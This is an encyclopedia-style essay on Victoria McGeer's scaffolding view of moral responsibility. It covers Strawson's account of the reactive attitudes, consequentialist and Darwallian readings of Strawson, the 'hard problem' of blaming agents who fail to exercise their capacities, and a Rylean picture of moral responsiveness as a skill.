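# The scaffolding view of blame and the capacity to be held responsible

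## What did Strawson argue in "Freedom and Resentment"?

The scaffolding view is a theory of moral responsibility that the philosopher Victoria McGeer has developed since about 2012, partly with Philip Pettit. Its main claim is that when people blame, resent, thank or forgive one another, their responses help to produce and maintain the capacity that makes someone a responsible agent, much as scaffolding holds up a building under construction. McGeer offers the theory as an answer to a question that the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson left open in a lecture to the British Academy in May 1962. The lecture changed how philosophers argue about free will, and the scaffolding view is hard to understand without it.

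### The trodden hand

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, starts from what he calls the commonplace that people care a great deal about the attitudes and intentions that others have towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, the pain may be as sharp as if he did it out of contempt or a wish to hurt you. But you will feel a resentment in the second case that you will not feel in the first. Benefits work in the same way. If a neighbour's scheme happens to do you some good that she never intended, you are better off, but you have no reason to be grateful to her. Sometimes the attitude is nearly the whole of the injury, as with a deliberate snub.

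Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for emotional responses to the regard, or lack of it, that people show one another. His examples include resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings, forgiveness and the kind of love that two adults can feel for each other. Michelle Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, credits him with bringing the term into philosophy. Strawson sees a demand for some degree of goodwill behind all of these attitudes, which varies with the relationship. On his account, making this demand just is being prone to resentment when people flout it.

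The attitudes also vary with a person's relation to the injury. You resent the man who trod on your hand. A bystander may feel indignation, which is something like resentment on your behalf. The man himself may feel guilt or remorse. Strawson thinks these three attitudes go together in any recognisable human being. Someone who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignation on anyone else's behalf would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubts that such a person is more than a conceptual possibility.

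Now suppose you learn that somebody pushed the man. Your resentment disappears, or ought to, because you have found out that he never failed to give you the regard you were owed. Your view of what sort of person he is and what you may expect of him stays the same. Being pushed is an excuse, a plea that removes blame for one act. "He didn't know" and "they left him no alternative" are also excuses.

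A third version of the case, put together from other examples in the lecture, involves a different kind of plea. The man treads on your hand on purpose because he has a delusion that you are about to kill him. Nobody pushed him and he meant to hurt you, so it is hard to find an ordinary excuse. Resentment still seems out of place, because of something about the man rather than the circumstances of the injury. Philosophers call this an exemption, which removes an agent from blame altogether or for a time. Strawson's lasting cases are young children and people with severe mental illness or compulsions. His temporary ones include great strain and post-hypnotic suggestion, where we say that someone "wasn't himself".

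When we exempt someone, our attitude towards him changes. Ordinarily we take what Strawson calls the participant attitude, in which we treat people as partners in relationships where each side makes demands on the other. Towards the deluded man we tend to shift to the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat, restrain or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. You can talk to someone you view in a wholly objective way, and even negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to reason or quarrel with him. We can also view normal adults this way, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or because dealing with them as equals has become exhausting, but Strawson doubts that anyone can keep it up for long.

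The three versions of the case show the difference between being fit to be held responsible and being blameworthy for a particular act, which the word "responsible" tends to obscure. In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) uses "being responsible" for the first, the general condition of having whatever an agent needs to be an appropriate target of reactive attitudes. The clumsy helper and the malicious stranger are both fit to be held responsible, though only the stranger is to blame. The deluded man is not fit while the delusion lasts, so we don't go on to weigh his guilt.

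Fitness can be a matter of degree. Strawson points out that parents cannot take either stance in its pure form towards a small child, who is only gradually becoming able to hold reactive attitudes and to be a proper object of them. Their treatment of the child is therefore a compromise, "constantly shifting in one direction". He adds that rehearsals turn by imperceptible steps into true performances. He makes these remarks almost in passing, to soften a contrast that he admits is crude, but they are an excellent starting point for a theory on which blame helps to make responsible agents.

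### Optimists and pessimists

Strawson described all this to settle a dispute about determinism. He says he does not know exactly what the thesis of determinism is. McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (2014), gives a rough version, on which the prior physical state of the universe and the laws of nature together fix every event, including human actions. If that is true, the malicious stranger was always going to step on your hand, and the question is whether you can still blame him.

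The people Strawson calls optimists think blame can be justified even if determinism is true, because condemnation and punishment steer conduct in directions society wants. On their view, blame requires freedom only in the sense that things like coercion, insanity and innocent ignorance are absent, which is compatible with determinism. These conditions matter because blame generally does nothing useful where they are present.

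Pessimists find this account appalling. Just punishment, they say, implies guilt; guilt implies responsibility; responsibility implies freedom; and freedom implies that determinism is false. They can grant that the optimist's kind of freedom exists, but they object that the person we blame must really deserve it, and that deserving it takes something more, which they try to express with phrases like "a genuinely free identification of the will with the act". Russell points out in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments* that the labels are unorthodox. Philosophers usually call the optimists classical compatibilists and the pessimists libertarians, who believe that we have the stronger freedom and that determinism would take it away. Strawson also mentions a moral sceptic, who thinks the notion of responsibility is confused whether determinism is true or false.

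Strawson agrees with the pessimist that the optimist justifies blame in the wrong way. If blaming the stranger would improve his behaviour, that gives us a motive for blaming him, but it is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as we understand it. The optimist speaks of policy, treatment and control, which are terms of the objective stance, and so in effect proposes that we take that stance towards every offender. McGeer goes further and argues that the optimist's position is incoherent. Optimists agree that only rational, self-governing agents are proper targets of blame, but then recommend managing those same agents with rewards and punishments, as though they could not reason or govern themselves.

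Strawson fills the gap in the optimist's account with the web of reactive attitudes. When we are indignant with an offender, we withdraw some of our goodwill because we still count him as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. An offender who feels guilt may accept punishment as his due rather than resent it as an injury. Words such as "desert" and "guilt" get their meaning from these attitudes. Strawson therefore agrees with the pessimist that talk of social usefulness leaves out something vital, but thinks the pessimist is wrong to look for it in metaphysics. He agrees with the optimist that ordinary facts about human life are a sufficient basis for blame, and in the essay's closing lines he also accepts that blame regulates conduct.

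An obvious worry about this settlement is that it explains what people mean when they say that someone deserves blame, but doesn't show that anyone does deserve it. A pessimist could accept the description and still ask whether our attitudes are justified.

### Why determinism is supposed not to matter

Strawson has three replies to that worry, and they are not equally good.

Strawson first returns to the pleas that lead us to drop resentment, and asks whether determinism would give everybody an excuse or an exemption. It would not excuse everybody, because determinism does not imply that nobody ever knows what he is doing or that every injury is an accident. Strawson remarks that if no injury ever showed ill will, the reason would be universal goodwill, not determinism. Nor could determinism exempt everybody, because abnormality cannot be the universal condition. And when we do exempt someone,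 such as the deluded man, it is never because we have concluded that determinism holds in his case.

Strawson later gave this argument up. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, recovers a little-known exchange from 1995 in which the Indian philosopher Rajendra Prasad objected to it. Even if determinism implies none of the recognised excuses and exemptions, Prasad argued, it might still make resentment inappropriate by itself. To rule that out, Strawson would have to assume that only the recognised pleas can make resentment inappropriate, which the pessimist denies. Strawson replied that Prasad had shown "conclusively" that the argument was either invalid or question-begging. Russell separately objects that the remark about abnormality conflates being abnormal with being incapacitated. Most people cannot be abnormal, but they could all lack some capacity that blame requires.

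Strawson's second reply is that we could not give up the reactive attitudes even if we had a theoretical reason to. Ordinary involvement with other people includes being open to resentment and gratitude, and he finds it "practically inconceivable" that a philosophical conviction could end this. He compares our commitment to these attitudes with our reliance on induction, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which we can refine but did not choose and could not give up. He thinks the framework of attitudes as a whole comes with human society and neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.

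Strawson's appeal to human nature is persuasive as psychology. Russell argues that it does not answer the sceptic, because being prone to resentment in general is different from being justified in any particular instance of it. If we discovered that somebody had secretly manipulated and conditioned everyone, we would no doubt still be capable of resentment, but every instance of it might be a mistake. This objection seems right, and it limits what an appeal to human nature can show.

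In his last reply, Strawson supposes that we could somehow choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes. He says the rational way to choose would be to weigh what human life would gain and lose without them, and that the truth of determinism would have no bearing on that. This argument has some force when the question is whether to keep the practice of blame as a whole, but it is much less help in deciding whether the stranger who trod on your hand deserves your resentment.

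After conceding the point to Prasad, Strawson adopted a simpler position, which De Mesel calls straight compatibilism. He accepted that we can rightly judge someone only if he could have acted otherwise, and explained in everyday terms that this means the agent was under no overwhelming compulsion, had the resources and opportunity to do something else, and ideally knew what he was doing and chose in the light of his own beliefs and preferences. In other late work, Strawson adds that "it simply wasn't in his nature" to help is no defence, and is more likely to strengthen our judgement against a man. De Mesel sees this as a shift of emphasis rather than a real break with the 1962 lecture. That is a fair reading, but it means the case for the irrelevance of determinism now depends on an account of what a responsible agent is able to do, and the lecture offers very little of one.

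### What the lecture leaves open

Russell collects Strawson's few scattered remarks about having a sense of reality, being open to reasoning, having some moral sense and acting from conscious purposes. Later philosophers have mostly filled the gap with reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them. R. Jay Wallace, who gave the best-known Strawsonian version in his 1994 book, divides this capacity into a power to grasp and apply moral reasons and a power to control one's behaviour in light of them. The malicious stranger has both powers. He can see that the pain he will cause you is a reason to put his foot somewhere else, and he can act on that reason, though he does not. The deluded man is so cut off from the facts that he cannot see what reasons he has. Explaining what it is to have a capacity but fail to use it is a separate and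 difficult problem.

A more basic question is how this capacity is connected with blame. Strawson tells us to learn what responsible agents are like by studying how people hold one another responsible, but why should that work? In *Gary Watson*, an essay about another philosopher in this tradition, Michael Smith asks whether it is correct to hold someone responsible because he is responsible, or whether he is responsible because it is correct to hold him responsible. Smith reads Strawson as giving the second answer but prefers the first himself.

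McGeer considers two comparisons. Being responsible might be like being fashionable, where whatever the accepted norms pick out as fashionable is fashionable, and no deeper fact could show the norms to be wrong. She thinks few people can really believe this about blame. Some societies have put animals on trial, and we want to say that those societies made a mistake, whatever their norms were. Alternatively, being responsible might be like being red. We pick out red things by how they look to us, but they have the property that makes them look that way even when no one is looking. Our reactions might similarly pick out a capacity that some agents have and others lack.

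Philosophers who tie responsibility to reasons-responsiveness usually accept this second picture, in which blame presupposes a capacity the agent already has. McGeer replies that blame also helps build and sustain that capacity.

McGeer sets this out most fully in *Scaffolding Agency*, which she wrote alone, as she did the 2014 paper on Strawson. She wrote *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015) with Pettit. That title is her name for the difficulty of explaining how someone can have the capacity to respond to a reason, fail to use that capacity, and be to blame for the failure.

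## Why read Strawson as saying that blame looks forward?

McGeer thinks Strawson was already moving toward this view. In her 2014 paper she calls him a consequentialist, someone who holds that a choice is right if it promotes the general good at least as well as any alternative. She admits few other readers agree. The optimist Strawson criticises seems to be a consequentialist, and most commentators think Strawson rejected that way of defending blame. Her evidence begins with the last paragraph of Strawson's lecture.

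### The optimist, radically modified

In that paragraph Strawson says that the optimist's view is right if we modify it "radically". The optimist is "far from wrong" to stress that practices expressing our moral attitudes help to regulate behaviour. If some of them turn out not to have the effects we believed, "we may have good reason for dropping or modifying those practices". The optimist goes wrong when he forgets that the practices express what we feel, and treats them as "merely devices we calculatingly employ for regulative purposes". Strawson adds that we cannot understand the kind of efficacy they have unless we remember that they express our feelings.

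McGeer's reading depends heavily on that last remark. Suppose a manager shows anger at a careless employee because a training course taught her that anger raises output. If the employee finds out, the anger will lose most of its force, because he now knows that she was handling him. McGeer thinks that sincere reactive attitudes, even harsh ones, convey that the angry person has not given up on the other as a moral agent and thinks him capable of doing better. Since people care a great deal about how others regard them, they tend to respond, and the exchange may move through protest or remorse to forgiveness. She takes Strawson to mean that blame regulates conduct by developing people's capacity to live up to moral demands.

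The mechanism is McGeer's reconstruction and goes beyond what Strawson's paragraph states. Strawson speaks there of regulating behaviour "in ways considered desirable" and does not mention anyone's capacities. The closest he comes in the lecture is an aside about parents and small children. The reconstruction is still reasonable, since Strawson insists that blame has a special kind of efficacy but does not describe it.

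### A tripod

McGeer compares Strawson's position to a tripod whose legs are naturalism, pragmatism and consequentialism. By naturalism she means his refusal to let metaphysical arguments overturn attitudes that belong to human nature. By pragmatism she means his attention to how people actually hold one another responsible. In practice we distinguish people who are fit to be held responsible from infants, animals and the deeply disturbed. McGeer infers that we must be reasonably good at detecting the property that makes the difference, so it cannot be a mysterious freedom beyond the facts as we know them. She calls this property co-reactivity, a readiness to respond to other people's reactive attitudes with fitting ones of one's own.

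The inference will not persuade a pessimist, because people can agree about whom to blame and still be wrong, as the societies that put animals on trial presumably were.

McGeer thinks Strawson needs the consequentialist leg because the other two leave him open to two complaints. One is that he has no standard for judging a society's practices of blame, and seems to accept them as a given part of human life. But he also says that we can modify and redirect these practices, and McGeer argues that this makes sense only if we can compare better and worse versions. She judges a practice by how well it regulates behaviour by developing or supporting people's moral understanding. She suggests this standard could guide research on criminal justice, where people disagree about how institutions should express blame.

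The other complaint is that Strawson never shows that the whole practice is fair. His appeal to what human life would gain and lose without the reactive attitudes strikes many critics as a change of subject. For a consequentialist, however, whether the practice is fair can only be a question about such gains and losses. As McGeer reads him, Strawson compares human life as we know it with a life without any of the relationships that involve these attitudes, and finds it obvious which is better.

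### Two questions about the trodden hand

If a stranger deliberately steps on your hand, we can ask why human beings have a practice of resenting such acts, and we can also ask what justifies you in resenting him.

On McGeer's reading, Strawson answers the first question as the optimist does. The ultimate or "external" rationale for the practice is that it regulates behaviour. His answer to the second question is closer to the pessimist's. You are entitled to resent the stranger because you presume that he has the capacity to be moved by the demand your resentment expresses. Results are not part of this "internal" justification, as McGeer calls it, so she can agree with the pessimist that blame is a response to what the stranger did.

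McGeer distinguishes direct from indirect consequentialism to explain why someone who thinks results are what finally matter can still leave the second answer alone. A direct consequentialist thinks people need only consider how much good they can do and act on that. An indirect consequentialist has the same test of which actions are right, but denies that people should always apply it when they deliberate. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, observed in 1874 that general happiness may be greater if people often act from motives other than promoting it. McGeer goes further and suggests that some goods may be impossible to produce by aiming at them directly.

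Her example, which she takes from Pettit, is friendship. Friendship makes the world better, but friends help you out of affection and more or less spontaneously. Someone who helps you move house only after working out that this would do the most good overall is not much of a friend. So a consequentialist who wants friendship to exist has reason to think like a friend instead of calculating.

This produces a dilemma. If she simply thinks like a friend, loyalty may lead her into something indefensible. If she keeps checking that her loyalty serves the general good, she has stopped thinking like a friend. Pettit's solution is for her to follow the norms of friendship until something unusual acts as a red warning light and prompts her to think again. In an illustration McGeer borrows from the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, you help a friend who asks you to help move an apartment,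 but you should at least stop and think if he asks you to help move a body.

### Exemptions as red lights

In McGeer's version of Strawson, the exempting conditions alert us when blaming someone would do no good. Most of the time we resent and thank one another without asking what good it will do. But if the man who trod on your hand starts to talk about your plot to kill him, you see that something is wrong and begin to wonder how to restrain him or get him help. You stop blaming him without having had to monitor the effects of your resentment. McGeer concedes that we may not always get such a warning. Psychopathy is a hard case for her, because many people feel strongly that psychopaths are responsible. She expects our view of what exempts someone to change as we learn more about psychiatric conditions.

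A further difficulty is that the exemptions do not cover everyone on whom blame does not work. They apply to people who cannot understand or meet a moral demand, but plenty of sane adults understand the demand and become more stubborn when blamed. With these adults, the only sign that it might be time to stop is that blame is not working. To notice this, you would have to watch the results of blame, which the exemptions were supposed to make unnecessary. Strawson's remark about dropping ineffective practices covers some of these cases, but somebody still has to study the effects.

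McGeer also wants to avoid suggesting that people who blame must have split personalities, sincerely resenting an offender while hiding from themselves what resentment is for. So on her account, the good we want is regulation through reactive engagement, and regulation by any other method would not be the same good. She compares this with argument. You can argue with someone while openly hoping to change her mind, but that goal does not entitle you to hit her on the head or slip her a hypnotic drug, even if she would end up with the same belief. Similarly, you can blame a man and hope that he will do better, provided you do not see his improvement as something you might just as well bring about some other way.

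This rules out the optimist's idea that we could swap blame for any tool that worked better, but it also raises a problem, because consequentialists normally compare different ways of reaching an end. If a drug made everyone considerate and nobody ever had to resent anything again, McGeer's Strawson would have to say that it failed to produce the good in question. A critic may suspect that the argument now depends entirely on respect for people as reasoning agents. McGeer can fairly reply that even critics of consequentialism allow goods of this kind, and that we can still compare one form of blame with another by its results. But this reply brings her much closer to her opponents than her title suggests.

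### The wrong kind of reason?

One sentence in the lecture seems to refute McGeer, because it denies that efficacy in regulating behaviour is even the right sort of basis for blame. Stephen Darwall, in his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint*, finds there the thesis that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible, which he calls "Strawson's Point". An offer of money for believing that it will rain gives you a reason to want the belief, but it is not evidence of rain. Similarly, Darwall thinks that the usefulness of blame may make us want the authority to blame someone, but does not show that we have it. Nor can you make yourself feel guilty by reflecting on how desirable guilt would be.

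This rests on a general theory of moral reasons. If a man is standing on your foot, your pain gives anyone who can help a reason to get him off it. But you can also demand that he move, which gives him a different kind of reason, one that applies to him as the person hurting you. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal. He holds that they form a closed circle with the ideas of authority, legitimate demand and accountability. Conclusions about what people are accountable for can follow only from premises that contain at least one of these ideas, and a premise about good outcomes contains none. He thinks the indirect consequentialist only postpones the problem, because the usefulness of a whole practice is still outside the circle.

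Dale Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, replies that Darwall has misread the lecture. The sentence about the right sort of basis belongs to an imaginary pessimist in a debate, and Strawson need not agree with all of it. When Strawson speaks for himself, he calls the optimist's utilitarianism "one-eyed", and both McGeer and Miller take him to be objecting that it leaves something out. This seems right as far as it goes. Strawson also says in his own voice that the pessimist has a "justified sense" that talk of social utility alone leaves out something vital. That commits him to thinking that utility is not enough, but it is much less clear whether he thinks it is the wrong kind of consideration altogether.

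Miller's main argument draws on Strawson's 1985 book *Skepticism and Naturalism*, which returns to the participant and objective stances. From the participant stance, some people are blameworthy, and usefulness looks like the wrong kind of reason to blame them. From the objective stance, human actions are natural events to explain, nobody is blameworthy, and consequences may be the only reasons we can see. Strawson denies that there is a superior standpoint from which to choose between the two. So, according to Miller, Darwall has mistaken how things look to a participant for Strawson's whole view.

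Miller then sketches his own theory. While we are detached, we can ask which dispositions to feel guilt and indignation would be best for people to have, and try to cultivate them. For example, someone might decide that she ought to be the kind of person who feels guilty about eating meat, and watch animal-rights videos until she does. At dinner, she would then simply judge that eating the steak is wrong. Miller argues that this keeps to Darwall's rule, because while detached we never conclude that anyone is blameworthy, only that we have reason to become people who will think so.

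Miller's answer deals with the logical objection only if we would reason as consequentialists when we take the detached view. Miller says that Strawson seems to take this for granted and that it needs an argument, which he doesn't supply.

McGeer also needs to separate the reasons for having a practice from the reasons we act on within it, but she does not always do so. When she first draws the distinction, she says the stranger's presumed capacity justifies you in resenting him. In her concluding remarks, she says a particular instance of blame is justified only so far as it helps to regulate conduct by scaffolding moral agency. The two claims conflict over an offender who understands exactly what he did but is on his deathbed and will never act again. His capacity makes him a proper target of your resentment, but your resentment can hardly improve his conduct, so under the later claim it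 is unjustified unless it helps someone else.

Darwall's objection does not apply to the claim about capacity, because nobody is offering usefulness as proof that the man is blameworthy. It is a serious problem for the later claim, and McGeer's theory may well commit her to that claim. She defines indirect consequentialism as a view about how people should deliberate, so which actions are right still depends on their results. Whether anyone can deserve blame on these terms is a separate question.

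### Readings without consequences

Other readers of Strawson explain the exemptions without asking what good blame does. Wallace argues that it is unfair to hold someone to a demand he cannot grasp or comply with. Gary Watson, as De Mesel reports, starts from a basic concern with other people's attitudes towards us. We express this concern in a demand for goodwill, and a distinctive stance of holding people responsible emerges only with that demand. On either account, we can say that the deluded man is exempt because we cannot properly make the demand of him. McGeer accepts much of this, but thinks it leaves Strawson without a full reply to his critics.

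The more usual reading is that Strawson wanted to avoid justifications of this kind altogether. Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, takes him to rest responsibility on neither libertarian metaphysics nor the social benefits of blame. Pamela Hieronymi's 2020 book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* presents him as wanting the optimist to "stop talking about consequences" and the pessimist to stop talking about determinism. McGeer can point out that Strawson proposed "giving the optimist something more to say". But what he adds is mostly about attitudes, and he also says that the general framework of attitudes neither calls for nor permits an external justification, which is hard to reconcile with an external rationale for blame.

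Strawson's later writings make her reading harder to defend. In his 1995 reply to Prasad, he gave conditions for acting responsibly that don't include the reactive attitudes. De Mesel explains this by separating two questions. The first is how the concept of responsibility operates, which Strawson answers with a traditional list of conditions. The second is why we have the concept at all, and the attitudes are essential to answering it. As De Mesel reconstructs his answer, we have the concept because human beings naturally care about the good or ill will that others show in their actions, and need to express that concern.

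If De Mesel is right, McGeer's reading doesn't fit the later Strawson in two respects. She makes co-reactivity the fundamental feature of a responsible agent, while Strawson lists knowledge, opportunity and choice as requirements and doesn't mention how the agent responds to other people's blame. He also explains why we have the concept of responsibility by appealing to a concern we express, not to a need to regulate conduct. Since De Mesel sees no real break between the earlier and later Strawson, both mismatches also count against McGeer's reading of the lecture. A defender of McGeer could reply that an attitude can both express a concern and regulate conduct. That is true, and close to what the closing paragraph says, but it doesn't follow that the regulation justifies the attitude.

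McGeer's argument that reform needs a consequentialist standard also has a gap. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, show that Strawson's 1961 paper "Social Morality and Individual Ideal" explains how people can criticise the morality of their own society by appealing to general ideas of justice, integrity and humanity, and condemning institutions as unjust, inhumane or corrupt. So a year before the lecture, Strawson already had a way to say that a practice of blame needs reform without adding up its results. McGeer quotes a phrase from this paper in her introduction but does not consider its account of criticism.

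### What Strawson meant, and whether the position needs him

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in McGeer's title. Strawson believed that blame regulates conduct, that it does so partly because it is sincere, and that we may have reason to drop practices that turn out not to work. Commentators who describe him simply as an opponent of the optimist have neglected these points, and McGeer is right to bring them back. But it is doubtful that he thought good results ultimately justify blame. McGeer could claim only that the function of blame is to regulate conduct. That would fit the text better, but it would no longer make Strawson a consequentialist.

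None of this decides whether the position is a good one. McGeer says that her aim is "promotional" as well as exegetical, and that the view deserves attention whether or not Strawson held it. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility*, a later paper, shows how someone might defend a similar position without relying on Strawson's authority. It reads him as explicitly claiming only that the optimist's story leaves out the reactive attitudes, and then fills that gap with its own argument. It argues that our practices of holding people responsible, taken as a whole, are justified because they regulate behaviour and because they make interpersonal relationships possible. The second reason would give the optimist some defence of blame even if it turned out to regulate behaviour poorly.

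The scaffolding view doesn't require consequentialism either. A person could accept that blame improves people's capacities and still insist that blame is right only when the offender deserves it, with the improvement as a welcome side effect. The view does require an account of a capacity that people can already have when they do wrong and that others' blame can still strengthen.

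## What kind of ability must a responsible agent have?

Philosophers who tie responsibility to a capacity usually picture that capacity as something fixed inside a person when she acts. McGeer thinks this picture makes it impossible to justify blaming anyone. Before arguing for this, she has to show that the capacity is real, and she uses the comparisons with fashion and redness to do so.

### Fashion, redness and the rats of Autun

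McGeer calls the view modelled on fashion conventionalist. On this view, the features that the norms of blame pick out are real, like the length of a pair of socks, but nothing about them dictates that the norms should favour them. One person can be wrong about fashion, for instance by thinking that white knee socks go with Bermuda shorts, but the people who set the norms can't all be wrong. If the editor of *Vogue* and her colleagues approve of the socks, the socks are fashionable. McGeer's other example, grammar, works the same way, even though it changes slowly and people need it to communicate.

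She calls the view modelled on redness "indicative". On this view, everyone can be wrong, for instance about the colour of an object that gives off a distorting haze, and scientists can correct such mistakes up to a point. But if they announced that most things that look red in good light are not red, we would suspect that they were no longer talking about redness.

The two views lead to different conclusions when opinion changes. Suppose people have always resented psychopaths for their ill will, and psychiatrists then discover that psychopaths cannot grasp moral demands at all. On the indicative view, we might conclude that psychopaths were never responsible. A conventionalist has to say they were responsible for as long as ill will was enough for responsibility under the norms, and stopped being responsible when the norms changed.

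McGeer rejects conventionalism because of animal trials such as that of the rats of Autun. In the sixteenth century the French lawyer Barthélemy Chassenée defended these rats against a felony charge of stealing grain, and won a judgement in their favour. In his arguments he never questioned whether a rat is the kind of thing one can accuse of a crime. If the norms of the day treated rats as proper targets of accusation, a conventionalist must accept that the rats were responsible agents. McGeer thinks that no rat deserves to stand trial. Our present norms may do better, but conventionalism does not guarantee that they will.

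A conventionalist can answer that our sense of what rats deserve is just our own norms, which we have absorbed so thoroughly that they feel like facts. McGeer admits that she has no neutral way to refute this. Anyone who thinks that a theory of responsibility must fit our intuitions about desert is already inclined to reject conventionalism, while a committed conventionalist will reject the test. She also concedes that someone might accept the test and still give it up for a theory with enough other advantages. So the example of the rats doesn't prove conventionalism false, but it does show what seems to be a serious drawback. A conventionalist can say that our norms differ from those of Autun, but not that the court overlooked something about rats that made them unfit to be held responsible.

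### Having a capacity and not using it

A defender of the indicative view still has to say which property our reactions detect, and the usual answer is reasons-responsiveness. Many reach this answer from Strawson's idea that resentment expresses a demand. McGeer finds that idea attractive because resentment feels like a protest and because the idea explains why we resent some of the creatures we live with and not others.

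We can easily say that the malicious stranger who trod on your hand had this capacity, but because he didn't use it, it is harder to explain what having it consisted in.

A good swimmer who is tied to a chair has the generic capacity to swim, because she knows how, but she lacks the specific capacity to swim here and now. McGeer and Pettit hold that blame requires a specific capacity to respond to the reasons the agent faces, while Wallace requires only the generic capacity. The man who was pushed on to your hand has the generic capacity to treat your pain as a reason, but the push prevents him from acting on it, so he has an excuse. On McGeer and Pettit's view, when we blame someone, we assume that nothing of this kind stood in her way.

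Some philosophers, including Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin, treat such capacities as dispositions like fragility. Randolph Clarke named this group the "new dispositionalists". A glass is fragile if its structure would make it shatter in a range of ordinary circumstances, such as when somebody drops or hits it. Similarly, a person is reasons-responsive if her psychological make-up would lead her to recognise and act on reasons in a wide range of circumstances. To find out whether she had the specific capacity on some occasion, we ask whether she would have responded in most situations very like the one she was in. Philosophers call this a counterfactual analysis because it explains what a person can do by what she would do in situations that did not arise.

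This analysis needs nothing mysterious. The structure of the glass explains why it breaks, and the make-up of a reliable person explains why she keeps her promises, so neither is a matter of luck. The analysis also allows for exceptions, since a fragile glass sometimes survives a fall and a reasons-responsive person sometimes ignores a reason. If anyone deserves blame, it must be for ignoring a reason in this way.

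### The hard problem

Suppose a friend promises to drive you home from hospital. She remembers the promise, she has a car and a free afternoon, and on almost any afternoon like this one she would have come. Today she stays on her sofa. She has no excuse, so she looks like a clear case of someone who deserves blame. But McGeer argues that on the dispositional analysis she doesn't deserve it. Her argument has roughly these steps:

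1. Your friend deserves blame only if she had the specific capacity to respond to her reasons for coming.
2. She had that capacity only if her make-up was such that she would have come in most situations very like this one.
3. If so, her make-up doesn't explain why she failed to come this time, and since she has no excuse, no obstacle explains it either.
4. The explanation must therefore be some chance factor, a glitch.
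5. Nobody deserves blame for a failure that is due to a glitch.
6. So your friend does not deserve blame.

The first step rules out blame for anyone who lacks the capacity, and the same steps apply to anyone who has it, so nobody would ever deserve blame. The glitch can count as "chance" here even if something in her brain or her surroundings caused it, as long as it isn't due to her in a way that could count against her.

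The dispositional analysis lets us say that your friend could have come, but only in the sense in which a racehorse could have run faster than it did. Suppose a horse has run the mile in under a hundred seconds in nearly every race this season. Today it is fit, the ground is good and the jockey rides well, but the horse comes in five seconds slow. The trainer can truly say that it could have run faster. He may be disappointed, but it would be odd for him to feel indignant, because he means only that this is a fast horse and something went slightly wrong. McGeer remarks that an agent who could have acted differently only in this sense seems to deserve consolation more than condemnation.

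McGeer says that we don't solve the problem by replying that there was no glitch and your friend was just lazy. Laziness does seem to count against a person, but we can still ask whether she had the capacity to overcome it this afternoon. If she didn't, we are blaming her for something she could do nothing about. If she did, we need to know why she failed to use that capacity, and the only explanation available is another glitch. The same problem arises for selfishness, bad temper, or any other trait offered as the real explanation.

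You could stop the regress by supposing that your friend has a special power to decide whether to exercise her capacities, which is what Strawson's pessimists wanted. McGeer grants that this power would at least make blame reasonable, but like Strawson, she doesn't want her theory to rely on it.

Another option is to reject the question about laziness. When the malicious stranger stamps on your hand, it seems strange to look for a glitch, because he wanted to hurt you or didn't care that he would. If resentment is simply a response to ill will, we don't need to know whether he could have overcome his malice. McGeer acknowledges that a growing number of philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Pamela Hieronymi, deny that blame depends on a capacity to comply with moral demands, and so would reject the first step of the argument. She has some sympathy with part of this tradition but leaves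 the dispute for another occasion.

So the hard problem is hard only for people who accept both that a blameworthy person must have been able to do better and that this ability is a disposition like a glass's fragility. McGeer wants to keep some version of the first claim and thinks the second causes the problem.

### Responding to reasons as a skill

Her alternative comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). As part of his argument that acting intelligently doesn't require a hidden act of thinking behind the visible one, Ryle distinguished intelligent capacities from habits. An adult walks along a pavement by habit, without minding his steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark has to think about what he is doing. He tests things out, tries not to repeat mistakes, and keeps using and improving any trick that works. Each performance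 of a habit is a copy of the last one, whereas in an intelligent practice "one performance is modified by its predecessors" and the agent "is still learning."

Habits and intelligent capacities also need different kinds of teaching. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he can do it without thinking. Reading maps takes thought, so he has to learn it through training, which Ryle describes as stimulating the pupil's own judgement by criticism and example. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017) discuss the same contrast in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a drilled circus seal does its tricks without a fault, but a skilful performer is also ready to correct lapses and learn from other people's examples.

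If responding to moral reasons were a habit, we might instil it with rewards and penalties, much as the optimist proposed. But if it is an intelligent capacity, the person we criticise has to understand the criticism and use it.

McGeer thinks this ability is an intelligent capacity, and adds it to Ryle's list alongside mountaineering and chess. She begins by saying that such capacities come in degrees and that a person's skill can change. She admits that a dispositionalist can say this too, since one glass can be more fragile than another, and the same glass can become more fragile over time. She distinguishes skills by how they change. They grow because the agent tries things, sees what happens and adjusts, and they fade when she stops. You will forget a language you spoke fluently as a child if you never use it, whereas a glass left in a cupboard stays fragile unless somebody heats it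 to toughen it. We don't notice the upkeep of the language we speak now because we practise it all day. A lapsed skill is usually easier to recover than it was to acquire, but recovering it still takes work.

The feedback a skill needs depends on the kind of skill. Someone learning to shoot can look at the target to see where her shots landed. A teacher will help her a great deal, perhaps so much that hardly anyone learns without one, but where the shots landed does not depend on anyone's opinion. Someone learning a language depends on other speakers in a stronger sense, because speaking well means following norms that she shares with them.

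McGeer puts moral reasons in the same class as language. These reasons largely concern how we ought to treat one another, which people work out together by arguing over what a norm demands and revising it as circumstances change. You may need to see how a colleague takes your joke before you can tell that it was cruel. Someone can be sensitive to a norm without always obeying it, because McGeer counts the ability to challenge a norm that seems objectionable as part of that sensitivity.

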